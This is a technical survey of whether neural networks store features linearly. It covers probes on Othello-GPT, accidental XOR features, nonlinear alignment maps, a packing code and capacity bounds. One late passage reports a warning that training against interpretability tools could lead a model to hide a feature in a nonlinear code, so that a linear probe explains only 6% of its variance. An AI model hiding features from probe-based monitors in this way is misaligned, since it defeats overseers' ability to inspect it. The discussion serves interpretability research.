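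In their 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues give a formal version of the narrower claims they call for, each about one feature, one location in one model and one set of inputs. Such a claim must also state in advance how much error is acceptable. The model linearly represents the feature at that location if there are weights W and a constant b such that

average of ℓ(Wh(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

Here h(x) is the activation vector for input x, y(x) is the feature's true value, ℓ measures the error, and ε is the largest acceptable average error. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, the average error is the error rate.

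If we set ε at 5%, the claim that Othello-GPT linearly represents "black, white or empty" is false at every layer that Nanda and colleagues probed. The separate claim that it linearly represents "mine, theirs or empty" is true from the third of those layers onwards, but that doesn't make the first claim true.

Whether the network represents colour linearly can also depend on the set of inputs. Nanda trained a linear probe for colour using only positions in which black was about to move, and it was almost perfectly accurate. In those positions "black" always means "mine", so the two features are indistinguishable. The claim that colour is linear is therefore true on half of the positions but false on the full set.

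Lee and colleagues treat the claim that a network forms a linearly readable feature as separate from the claim that it uses the feature. The distinction matters for Othello-GPT because, late in the game, the network often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly. It may have a shortcut for positions with few empty tiles. But changing the board directions in the second half of the game changed the predicted moves, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11 per position. The network therefore seems to use its board representation even when it has another way to find legal moves.

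The definition makes individual claims refutable, but it tests linear readout, which is a weaker condition than linear storage. A linear classifier can separate seven points on a circle, so days of the week arranged in a circle would pass, even though the survey lists such circular features as counterexamples. The definition also doesn't specify which features to test, so a general claim that networks store most features linearly still depends on which features we count.

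### XORs with no obvious use

An XOR can also be linearly readable where the model has no apparent need for it. Rohin Shah suggested that when language models represent two features linearly, they often represent the XOR of those features linearly too. Marks (2024) set out to disprove this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, but the experiments supported it.

Marks used about 3,000 true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them with "not". Half began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:", as in "Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand." Marks trained linear probes on Llama-2-13B's layer 14 activation vectors at the final full stop. The probes almost perfectly identified the statements that contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not", a combination with no obvious meaning or use to the model. The same thing happened with other arbitrary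 pairs of features, such as whether a passage of random text ended with "true" or "false", and whether the next word was "banana" or "shed".

Such XORs could be useful for many different computations. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, and the model also stores their XOR along a separate direction. A later layer can then compute any yes-or-no function of a and b with a weighted sum. For example, "both a and b" is (a + b − XOR)/2. But a model doesn't have room to store an XOR for every combination of features. Twenty features have 190 pairwise XORs, and more than a million XORs of two or more features.

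To test whether any deep network produces such combinations by accident, Marks shuffled the weights of Llama-2-13B. Probes could still recognise "Alice" and "not" but did no better than 75% on their XOR. A probe that detects whether at least one of the words is present would also get 75%, since it is wrong only when both are. The XOR therefore depended on what the model had learned in training, even if the model had no use for the XOR itself.

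Marks favored the explanation that the model computes many other features for other purposes, and that some of these may be slightly correlated with particular combinations of "Alice" and "not". A probe could add up their weak signals. A commenter on the post suggested interference. If some of the same attention heads carry both features, the model may represent "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is also present.

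Even a small difference of this kind could be enough for a linear probe to find the XOR. Suppose that statements with both "Alice" and "not" have an extra 0.1 along some third direction, and no other statements do. The XOR then equals a + b minus 20 times the amount along that direction. A probe can learn such a large weight as long as the random variation in that direction is much smaller than 0.1. The XOR accounted for much less of the variation in Marks's activation vectors than "Alice" or "not" did, which supports the explanations in which the XOR is there by accident.

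Othello-GPT is evidence against the broadest version of the claim. A disc's colour is an XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. The network represents the first linearly, and very probably the second too. If networks always represented such XORs linearly, linear probes for colour would have worked. Another researcher reported preliminary results from a different language model in which probes for an XOR reached at most 75% accuracy.

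Where such XORs exist, they could make linear probes trained on narrow data generalize poorly. Suppose we train a probe for truth only on statements without "not". In that data, "true" and "true XOR contains not" always agree, so the probe may rely on both. On statements with "not", they always disagree. If both signals are equally strong and the probe gives them equal weight, they cancel out and the probe does no better than chance. If the XOR's signal and its weight are both a fifth as large, it cancels only 4% of the main signal. Marks found that a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but that probes transferred less well between statements with and without "not".

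These XORs also make the formal definition of formation easier to satisfy. "Alice XOR not" satisfies that definition in Llama-2-13B, even though it may be only a by-product of other calculations.

### Any algorithm in almost any network

Interventions can also support false conclusions if they allow arbitrary nonlinear codes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers look for a part of the activation vector that plays the role of one of the algorithm's variables, replace that part with its value from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

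One of their tests uses sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable that records whether the giver is the first or second person named. If we copy this variable's value from a sentence where the first person is the giver, the algorithm's answer changes to "Kristi".

The variable may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers first apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to the activation vector. This produces an equally long list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. They swap those numbers, apply the inverse map to get a new activation vector, and run the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the output matches the algorithm's answer. Earlier researchers usually used only linear maps, such as rotations.

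Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activation vectors at every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that leads to it.
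- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, this is because an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Each input has its own activation vector, so the map can identify the sentence from that vector. After the swap, the inverse map can return any activation vector that makes the rest of the network output "Kristi", even if the network contains nothing resembling the variable.

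The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and maps made from small invertible neural networks. Only the larger models had learned to complete the sentences correctly. Yet nonlinear maps achieved perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size, and did somewhat less well only on the trained versions of the two smallest models. The theorem doesn't cover the result for untrained models, because it applies only to models that solve the task.

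For the largest model, an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the original task, so they may have supplied part of the solution themselves.

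The nonlinear maps could not learn everything. On a different task, checking whether vectors were equal, they scored only about 50% for an algorithm that had to copy the whole first vector. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited size. In the sentence task, the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names absent from training. A map that had found how the model tracks the giver should have worked for new names too.

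Sutter and colleagues recommend restricting the map to linear functions when there is good reason to expect a linear code. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do this. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Because of it, a specific proposal about the form of a nonlinear code, such as a circle, is much easier to test than the claim that some nonlinear map exists.

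Testing a probe on an untrained network and on unfamiliar inputs can show that the probe is computing the answer itself. Li's nonlinear probe passed the first test because it did poorly on an untrained Othello-GPT. It had found real information about the board in the trained network, but its success couldn't show whether the network stored the discs' colours or simpler features from which the probe could compute them.

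## Two numbers in one dimension: what a nonlinear code gains and costs

In an appendix to *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues described a simple nonlinear code that packs two numbers into one. They doubted that large models rely on such codes and gave several reasons, most of which we can check by calculation.

### Packing and unpacking

Suppose a layer has to pass on two values, x and y, through a single number t. Both values are at least 0 and less than 1. The code uses a whole number Z and sets

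t = (floor(Zx) + y)/Z

where floor rounds down to the nearest whole number. This divides the range of t into Z equal bins. The choice of bin records x roughly, and the position within the bin records y.

With Z = 4, x = 0.6 and y = 0.3, Zx is 2.4, which rounds down to 2, so t = (2 + 0.3)/4 = 0.575. To decode t, we multiply it by 4 and get 2.3. The whole part, 2, means x was between 0.5 and 0.75, so the best guess is the midpoint, 0.625. The fractional part, 0.3, is y.

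The code recovers y exactly, but its estimate of x can be off by up to half a bin. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average squared error is 1/(12Z²), or about 0.009 at Z = 3.

A linear code does much worse. If it sets t = x and always decodes y as 0.5, the average squared error is the variance of y, 1/12 or about 0.083. If it sets t to the average of x and y and decodes both as t, the errors again add up to 1/12. Every weighted sum of x and y gives this total with its best linear readout. Even with an ideal nonlinear decoder, the best weighted sum (x + y/3) only reduces the total to about 0.077. Nearly all of the improvement therefore requires a nonlinear encoder too.

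In theory, a larger Z always reduces the error, but x and y have to share the precision of t. If t has 256 distinguishable levels, Z = 16 leaves 16 levels for each.

A linear probe would give a misleading picture of this code. At Z = 4, t is always within 0.25 of x, and the probe can explain 88% of the variance in x. It can explain only 6% of the variance in y, although the proper decoder recovers y exactly. A researcher using it would probably conclude that the layer stores x as a direction and hardly stores y.

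Interventions would be confusing too, because which number they change depends on their size. In the example above, adding 0.25 to t raises the decoded x from 0.625 to 0.875 and leaves y at 0.3. Adding 0.1 instead leaves x unchanged and raises y to 0.7.

Elhage and colleagues did not think this would be a fundamental obstacle to interpretability. Researchers could still find the direction that carries t and trace the circuits that pack values into it and unpack them. It would become a serious problem if the model did complex calculations on the values while they were still packed, but Elhage and colleagues considered that unlikely.

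### Steep ramps and noise

A network of ReLU neurons cannot compute floor exactly. Its output changes continuously with its input, whereas floor(4x) jumps from 1 to 2 when x reaches 0.5. The network can approximate each jump with a steep ramp.

Suppose one ramp runs from x = 0.49 to x = 0.51. At x = 0.5 it gives 1.5 instead of 2. With y = 0.3, t becomes (1.5 + 0.3)/4 = 0.45, which decodes to x = 0.375 and y = 0.8. The error in x is tolerable, but y is badly wrong. Three ramps of this width affect 6% of the possible values of x. Unpacking also involves jumps, so it needs its own ramps. Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss for a range of widths and found that the code still beat the linear ones with only three bins and ramps as wide as 0.1.

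Noise is a bigger problem, because unpacking multiplies any error in t by Z. If x = 0.6 and y = 0.98, t is 0.745. An error of −0.01 in t lowers the decoded y by 0.04. An error of +0.01 pushes t into the next bin, so the decoder returns x = 0.875 and y = 0.02.

Noise limits how finely a network can pack two numbers into one dimension. If t has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total squared error with three bins rises from 0.009 to about 0.027. With ten bins, it rises from less than 0.001 to about 0.065, so the finer code is now worse.

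In a real network, much of the noise would be interference from other features. If the noise is about 0.1, as with ten active features in the earlier 1,000-dimensional example, the three-bin code has a total squared error of about 0.16, compared with 0.09 for storing only x.

A network could protect the code from noise by leaving gaps between the bins. If y uses only the middle 80% of each bin, noise of 0.01 rarely pushes t into the wrong bin, and the three-bin error falls back to about 0.011. The unpacking ramps can also sit in the gaps, where they affect few inputs. The network could instead store t on a larger scale so that the noise matters less, but t would then interfere more with everything else in the stream.

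### How many neurons it takes

One of Elhage and colleagues' objections to this kind of code is the number of neurons it needs. They estimated that packing and unpacking together take 12 neurons per bin, so the code would start to beat linear compression at three bins, or 36 neurons.

That estimate looks too high. A ramp that starts at a and has width ε needs only two ReLU neurons:

ReLU(x − a)/ε − ReLU(x − a − ε)/ε

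This is 0 before the ramp and 1 after it. Rounding 3x down takes two ramps, and therefore four neurons, and a fifth can pass on y. Unpacking applies the same staircase to t. If s is the height of the staircase at t, the guess for x is (s + 0.5)/3 and the guess for y is 3t − s. Both guesses use s, so unpacking also takes four neurons for the staircase and a fifth to pass on t, which brings the total to ten. Two bins would need only six neurons, and their error of 0.021, ignoring the ramps, is still well below the linear code's 0.083.

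Ten neurons are still a lot to use to save one dimension. A model with a 512-dimensional stream typically has 2,048 neurons per MLP layer. Using that many for packing would free about 57 dimensions at 36 neurons each, or about 205 at ten. Neurons used for this can't do anything else, whereas superposition needs no extra neurons to store features.

Packing x and y into one dimension frees space in the residual stream only if the model also cancels the originals. Layers can only add to the stream, so the model must write the negatives of x and y into it.

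### Whether training would find it

Elhage and colleagues also suspected that such codes are hard to learn, because the steep ramps need precise tuning and the two halves of the code have to match.

The three-bin code shows how serious the second problem could be. Suppose a network has learned to store x and always guess 0.5 for y, with an error of 0.083. If only the encoder switches to packing, and the decoder still reads t as x, the error rises to 0.102. If only the decoder switches, it reads a meaningless y from the position of x within its bin, and the error rises to 0.176. Either change alone makes the network worse. Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes small changes that reduce the loss, so it is not obvious how it would begin the switch. There may be a more gradual route, but these figures support Elhage and colleagues' suspicion.

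The ramps also require large weights. A ramp 0.02 wide needs weights of 50 and −50, which almost cancel outside the ramp, and weight decay would penalise both.

If training fails to find the code in a small experiment, that is only weak evidence that the code is useless. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes a toy model that had looked like a possible counterexample to linear features. The model memorised datasets of up to about 1,000 examples and learned general features from those with more than 10,000, but researchers couldn't explain what it did in between. They retrained it with different learning rates and found that this behaviour was partly a failure of training. The memorising solution had the lowest training loss for datasets of up to about 500,000 examples, but training had often missed it. The researchers blamed the model's small number of hidden dimensions,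 which makes training harder, and expected the problem to be much less common in realistic models.

Training can find some nonlinear codes. Lee and colleagues list one example, a recurrent network that stores the position of each token in concentric layers, like an onion. Some nonlinear codes are therefore easier to learn than others, and the packing scheme seems especially hard to learn.

### Using a packed value

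The remaining objection is that most of a network's computation is linear, so it must unpack the values before using them in the normal way. Elhage and colleagues concluded that packing would probably be worthwhile only for saving space in the residual stream across many layers.

A network can use a packed value without fully unpacking it. John Hewitt points out in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that an MLP layer begins with weighted sums, but its neurons together can approximate quite complex functions. Suppose a later layer needs ReLU(y − 0.5), which is positive only when y is above 0.5. One neuron can compute this if the stream stores y as a direction. Computing it from t with three bins takes seven neurons, because the function has to rise in each bin and drop back to zero at the two boundaries between them. A single layer can still do this. Combining y with other features,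 such as whether the text is in French, would usually be harder.

Attention creates another difficulty. It can copy a packed value from one token to another intact, but it often averages information from several tokens, and packed values don't decode correctly after averaging. Suppose one token has x = 0.6 and y = 0.3, and another has x = 0.9 and y = 0.7. With Z = 4, their packed values are 0.575 and 0.925. These average to 0.75, which decodes to x = 0.875 and y = 0, but the correct averages are x = 0.75 and y = 0.5. A linear code would have preserved both.

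Transformers also rescale the activation vector, which Hewitt lists as one reason they are less linear than they look. If other active features make the vector longer, rescaling could shrink t by 10%, from 0.575 to 0.5175. The decoded y would then fall from 0.3 to 0.07. In a linear code, each value would shrink by only 10%.

### The comparison with superposition

In the example so far, x and y are present on every input and share a single dimension. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that this is close to a worst case for superposition, which works best for sparse features in many dimensions.

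We can see how much sparsity matters by reusing the earlier calculation for two features in one dimension, where superposition stores them as an antipodal pair. The figures for the packed code assume exact jumps, no noise and the best possible guess for x in each bin.

| Each value is present on | Store x, guess the average for y | Superposition | Packing with three bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of inputs | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.009 |
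| 10% of inputs | 0.031 | 0.0033 | 0.0018 |
| 1% of inputs | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.00018 |

The packed code has a lower error than superposition when each value is present on more than about 5.5% of inputs. At 1%, superposition's error is more than five times smaller. Using more bins would reduce the packed code's error, but it would also require more neurons and make the code less tolerant of noise.

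Sparse values are also particularly sensitive to noise in this scheme. When x is present and y is absent, t often lies exactly on the boundary between two bins. A tiny negative error then makes the decoder output a y close to 1 instead of 0. The network would need gaps between the bins to prevent this.

More dimensions would help superposition because the overlaps between feature directions become smaller, while each pair of numbers packed into one dimension would still need its own neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected superposition to scale better in large models, but they called this an intuition and thought nonlinear compression might remain competitive. Which method is better also depends on whether a network only has to store the features or must be able to read them with a weighted sum. This distinction matters for the capacity limits in *How Many Features Can a Language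 Model Store* (2026).

### When a nonlinear code might pay

Lee and colleagues trace one of the earliest explanations for linear features to Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who suggested that networks may prefer information they can retrieve "cheaply". In their note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, they favour sparse autoencoders over more powerful methods of finding features. A sparse autoencoder reads each feature with a weighted sum and a ReLU, much as the network's next layer would. A more powerful method could recover features that the network could not easily use.

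Lee and colleagues consider this explanation largely speculative and say nobody yet knows why some features are linear and others aren't. If the explanation is right, nonlinear codes should appear where retrieval is rare or space is unusually scarce.

Nonlinear storage is most clearly useful for information that a network needs much later. Suppose a model packs two values into one dimension at layer 5 and unpacks them at layer 40. It packs and unpacks them only once, and has an extra dimension available for most of the layers in between. Unpacking them at layer 8 would take just as much computation but free the dimension for far fewer layers. Elhage and colleagues mention a similar hypothesis in neuroscience, that a brain area computes with a sparse code and compresses it to send it to another area through a small number of nerve fibres.

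The number of later computations that use the information should also matter, though this is an inference from the neuron counts, not an argument that Elhage and colleagues make. Each simple function of y took seven neurons to compute from the packed code and one from a linear code. If several neurons in the same layer use y, unpacking it first takes fewer neurons overall. But once the model has written y back into the stream as a direction, the packed code no longer saves space. A value that only one later layer reads is therefore a much better candidate for packing than one that every layer uses, such as the board in Othello-GPT.

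Features that are active on most inputs are also candidates for packing, because superposition handles them badly, and the table suggests that packing is most useful for them. However, a feature that is always active and important is easily worth its own dimension. Packing would help only if there were more such features than spare dimensions, and it isn't clear how often this happens in a large model.

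A network can use a much denser code for values that never occur together. Elhage and colleagues give the example of reaching for one of several targets that are too far apart to reach at once. A network that has to represent only one target at a time can tolerate extreme superposition. Sounds and images can contain many frequencies at once, and the network may need to represent them all together, so the same density may not work for them.

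But mutual exclusivity alone doesn't make a nonlinear code better. In the earlier example of 100 directions spaced evenly around a circle, the active feature's readout was 1 and its neighbours' were 0.998. If the directions stand for mutually exclusive items, each always at full strength, a neuron with a bias of −0.998 responds only to its own item. This needs just two dimensions and one neuron per item, though the margin is so small that it works only with very little noise. On a straight line, a single neuron can pick out only the items at the two ends, and the rest require a more complicated readout. The case for a nonlinear code is therefore strongest when the network can't spare even a second dimension.

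Trained networks sometimes use more neurons than they need to represent such values. A curve in an image has one orientation at a time, so a network could represent the angle with one or two neurons. But according to the May 2023 update, researchers found about ten neurons in a vision network, each responding to a different range of angles.

Packing would be more practical if a network had spare neurons, especially where it has to pass information through a very narrow layer. This is also an inference from the neuron counts. It is unclear whether large language models ever have spare neurons, since they can use extra ones to store facts or detect more features.

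Memorised information may be another exception. A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested that a network can fit the boundaries of a nonlinear code closely around the examples it has memorised. Inputs it hasn't seen may fall on the wrong side of a boundary, so the code is less useful for them. If so, networks should store arbitrary facts nonlinearly more often than general concepts, but the commenter offered no experiment.

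### The case that networks are almost linear

That discussion was about *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge argues that trained networks usually store information linearly, and calls the argument "pretty speculative" but supported by a surprising amount of circumstantial evidence.

The claim is about a network's internal representations, since the network as a whole is clearly nonlinear. Millidge suggests thinking of the network as a nonlinear encoder and a nonlinear decoder with an approximately linear space between them. Adding two vectors in that space should combine the features they represent, and lengthening a vector should strengthen its feature. In the comments, Millidge guessed that networks' feature representations are about 90% linear, but called this "a completely uncalibrated number".

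Image generators have directions for properties such as "wearing sunglasses" and "long hair", and moving along them produces recognisable images. Researchers can often remove a concept from a model by erasing a small set of directions. Linear probes work well for many features, including whether a statement is true.

People can also average the weights of two related models, or add together the weight changes from separate rounds of training, and often get a model that works. This is weaker evidence about how activations store features. For example, two models could both use the packing scheme with the same bins, and averaging their identical ramps would preserve it.

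Millidge offers several reasons why training might favour linear codes:

- Gradient descent tends to find simple solutions and has trouble learning strongly nonlinear functions.
- ReLU and similar functions are themselves close to linear.
- Linear codes generalise well, which matters when a network is too small to memorise its training data.
- In theory, very wide networks change so little during training that a linear approximation describes them well.

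The last reason is the weakest. A commenter pointed to research showing that this approximation fails to explain how well realistic networks perform, and Millidge agreed that the theory was wrong in its details.

Another commenter added that nonlinear codes may react unpredictably to the interference that superposition causes. Suppose a feature's value is the square of the activation along some direction, and interference adds 0.1 to that activation. The value changes by 0.01 if the activation was 0, but by 0.21 if it was 1. A linear readout would change by 0.1 in both cases. The commenter suspected that someone could prove linear codes to be the most robust in general, but didn't have a proof.

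The packing scheme suggests that such a proof would need qualifications. Interference disrupts y badly, but rounding protects x, which changes only if t crosses into another bin. In the original example, t could move anywhere between 0.5 and 0.75 without changing the decoded x. Nonlinear codes can therefore remove interference as well as magnify it, depending on how steeply the decoder responds to t.

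Hewitt warns against treating the structure of a transformer as evidence for linearity. The layers' contributions to the residual stream add up, but they depend on one another nonlinearly. If researchers add a vector to the stream at layer 10, every later layer may change what it adds, so the effect at layer 30 need not resemble the original vector. A network without a residual stream can also be written as a sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 for the latest layer and 0 for the others. Hewitt accepts that steering and other linear methods work to some extent, and that residual connections may make additive codes easier to learn, but the methods have to be judged by their results.

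Those results mostly support the weak version of the linear hypothesis. They provide much less evidence about whether 90% of features are linear, because researchers don't have a complete list of features to count. A commenter on Millidge's post also cited experiments in which researchers erased a concept from a representation so that one type of nonlinear classifier could no longer recover it. Other types still could, so the information about that concept probably wasn't confined to a few directions.

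Millidge recognised that the apparent linearity could be an illusion, because people may miss nonlinear features, and also warned that training a model against interpretability tools could push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear representations. If developers penalised a model whenever a linear probe detected some feature, a model using the four-bin code would only need to move that feature from the role of x to the role of y. The share of the feature's variance that the probe can explain would fall from 88% to 6%, and later layers could recover its value more accurately than before.

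## How many features fit: linear against nonlinear readout

The packing scheme needs nonlinear computation both to store values and to read them. A network could instead store its features linearly, as directions, and use nonlinear computation only to read them. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng compared how many dimensions a layer needs with linear and nonlinear readout.

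The setup is a layer with d dimensions that stores m possible features linearly. At most k features are active on any input, and active features have values between −1 and 1. The problem is to find the smallest d for which a decoder can recover every feature's value to within an error ε, whichever features are active.

### Nonlinear readout: compressed sensing

For nonlinear decoders, the answer comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs a long list of numbers from far fewer measurements when most of the numbers are zero. In 2006, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others showed that if only k of the m values are nonzero, about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover all m exactly.

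Basis pursuit is one decoder that achieves this. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation vector, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation vector is (0.6, 0.8). The dot products with the three directions are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so all three features seem to be present. But the vector could come from the first feature at 0.6 and the second at 0.8, which sum to 1.4, or from the third feature alone at 1. Basis pursuit picks the third feature alone because 1 is the smallest possible sum. In this layer, it recovers any single active feature exactly, which three weighted sums of a two-dimensional vector can't do. However, a single neuron can't perform basis pursuit, because it requires comparing different combinations of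 features that could produce the whole vector.

### Linear readout: how the overlaps add up

Garg and colleagues prove that about k²·log m dimensions are enough for linear readout. They give each feature a random direction whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d. The dot product of two such directions is an average of d random signs, so it is usually close to zero. The probability that its size exceeds a limit μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). This bound falls so quickly as d grows that, with slightly more than 4 ln(m)/μ² dimensions, every pair of features will probably be within the limit.

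If k features are active, their interference with any readout adds up to at most kμ. To keep this below ε, we can set μ = ε/k, which gives

d ≈ 4k² ln(m)/ε²

If twice as many features can be active at once, each pair can overlap at most half as much, and halving the overlap takes four times as many dimensions. The total number of features matters much less, because for a fixed number of active features k, it can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions d.

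If there are a million features and at most 50 are active at once, then, ignoring constants, nonlinear readout needs about 50 × ln(20,000) ≈ 500 dimensions, and linear readout needs about 2,500 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 35,000.

These figures show how the requirements grow, but they are poor estimates for any particular model. If we include the constants and allow an error of 0.5, the formula above gives about 550,000 dimensions, which is more than half the number needed to give every feature its own.

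### Why a better arrangement doesn't help much

Garg and colleagues also prove that every linear scheme needs at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, or 6,300 in the example, again ignoring constants. Better directions can therefore reduce the number of dimensions by little more than a logarithmic factor.

The proof uses an m-by-m matrix in which the entry in row i and column j is how strongly the readout for feature i responds to feature j. Ideally, the diagonal entries are 1 and all the others are 0. But each feature's direction and readout weights consist of only d numbers each, so the matrix can have at most d linearly independent rows. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere must have many linearly independent rows. So if d is too small, some off-diagonal entries must be large.

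One such entry is not enough to cause an error above ε, so the proof applies Alon's result to every sufficiently large group of features. In the example, if d is too small, any group of about 5,000 features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/50. Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that the million features contain at least 100 million such pairs. That is an average of 100 per readout, so at least one readout receives interference above ε/50 from 100 or more features. At least 50 of these interference terms have the same sign, so an input that activates those 50 features produces an error larger than ε.

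### Adding a ReLU

In the toy model, a ReLU after the weighted sum made superposition much more accurate, but it does not avoid this lower bound. Garg and colleagues prove the same bound for features that are either on or off, where the readout only has to exceed some threshold when the feature is on and not when it is off. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if its output is positive when the feature is on and zero when it is off, the weighted sum must already be higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it. The same argument holds with a bias added, or with any other activation function that never decreases.

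The lower bound is consistent with the toy model because the two results use different standards. In the toy model, an antipodal pair with a ReLU fails when both features are active, but this adds little to the average loss because it happens rarely. The lower bound applies to readouts that must work for every combination of features.

### What the bounds imply about directions

Garg and colleagues show that features can be linearly readable without having nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the one for "happy" is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away. The readout weights (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" recover both features exactly, because each feature's readout weights are perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

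A more extreme construction adds one long vector to every feature's direction and a different long vector to every feature's readout weights. If the added vectors are three times as long as the originals, the directions of any two features have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. A feature's direction and its own readout weights have a similarity of only about 0.1. The readouts still work, but the construction needs more dimensions.

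If all directions and readout weights have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each feature's readout weights must nearly match its direction, and different features must have nearly perpendicular directions. Longer vectors don't have to meet these conditions, so finding two similar directions in a real model doesn't prove that the model confuses the two features. This also helps explain why a sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder can learn different directions for the same feature.

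### Worst cases and typical inputs

The k² requirement arises because the guarantee must cover every combination of k features. The proof works by finding 50 features that all push one readout in the same direction. If we choose the 50 active features without regard to their directions, much of the positive and negative interference cancels, and the total interference typically grows with √k instead of k.

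Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, calculates what this saves. For random directions and a fixed set of active features, all m readouts are accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

With 50 of a million features active, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 7,600 dimensions, compared with 550,000 for the guarantee that covers every combination of active features. Large language models have residual streams of about the smaller size, so they could plausibly read most features linearly on most inputs.

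The table compares the requirements for 50 active features out of a million, again ignoring constants.

| Active features | Readout | Dimensions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any combination | Nonlinear, sufficient | k·log(m/k) | 500 |
| Any combination | Linear, sufficient | k²·log m | 35,000 |
| Any combination | Linear, necessary | (k²/log k)·log(m/k) | 6,300 |
| Typical combination | Linear, sufficient | k·log m | 700 |

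*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) finds the same difference for on-or-off features read out with a ReLU. In a layer with 10,000 dimensions and a million features, its formulas allow about 720 active features on random inputs but only about 27 in the worst case, ignoring constants.

Real inputs are neither random nor chosen to cause errors. When related features such as "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions and occur together, their interference can add up instead of cancelling.

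### The price of immediate readability

Being able to read any feature in one step, whatever else is active, raises the number of dimensions needed from 500 to 35,000. A network that is short of dimensions can therefore benefit from decoding its features nonlinearly, even if it stores all of them as directions. The benefit is greatest if unusual combinations of features matter. On typical inputs, the table shows that linear readout needs only slightly more dimensions than nonlinear readout.

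A network could decode nonlinearly in several rounds. It would estimate the features with weighted sums, keep the strongest, subtract their contribution from the activation vector, and then estimate more features from what remains. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can run this general kind of procedure, but says it is unknown to what extent language models do. If they do, an ordinary sparse autoencoder may miss some of their features, because its encoder estimates all features in a single step.

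Vompa tested autoencoders with several rounds of decoding on the language model Qwen3-4B. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions of a one-step TopK autoencoder raised the model's loss by 0.100. An autoencoder that picked out one feature at a time over 32 rounds raised it by only 0.041. But one that adjusted all its estimates in every round raised it by 0.098 with four rounds and 0.132 with 16. The benefit of using several rounds therefore depends on the algorithm, and the experiment doesn't show that the model itself decodes in rounds.

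A network also may not need to make every feature readable at once. As Garg and colleagues point out, each neuron in the next layer computes only one weighted sum. A layer with 2,048 neurons can't read a million features separately, however well they are stored. A network could make its most-used features easy to read and let the others interfere more, though this is an inference from the neuron count, not part of the theorem.

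### What the theorem leaves open

Both sides of the comparison assume linear storage, so the theorem doesn't show how much a network could save by storing features nonlinearly. For example, a network could store a list of each active feature's index and value, which takes only 100 numbers for 50 active features. Vompa notes that such codes are fragile, because a small error in an index changes it to that of an unrelated feature.

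Counting gives a lower bound on the number of dimensions any code needs. There are about 2⁷⁸² ways to choose 50 features out of a million, so recording the choice takes about 782 bits. If each dimension has 256 distinguishable levels, it holds 8 bits, so even a perfect code needs at least 98 dimensions. Switching from linear to nonlinear readout reduces the number of dimensions from 35,000 to 500, which appears to be most of the possible saving in this example. Nonlinear storage could reduce the 500 further, but to no fewer than about 100.

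Garg and colleagues leave open the question of when features stored nonlinearly can still be read linearly. For example, an earlier layer might adjust its output to cancel interference in advance. Vompa tried this in simulations by choosing the strengths of the active features to separate their readouts as much as possible from those of the inactive ones. This worked better than just adding the feature directions.

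The theorem also does not establish which directions training finds. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, examined 40 published sets of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the MLP layers of a language model. For each set, they calculated how many features must be active before, in the worst case, some feature cannot be read linearly. In all 40 sets, that number was 4 to 40 lower than for a random set of the same size.

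Autoencoders trained on a model with random weights learned directions that interfered with one another only slightly more than random directions do. The extra interference in trained models therefore probably comes from what those models learned. It isn't necessarily a defect, because directions that reflect real relationships between features may be useful enough to justify some worst-case errors.

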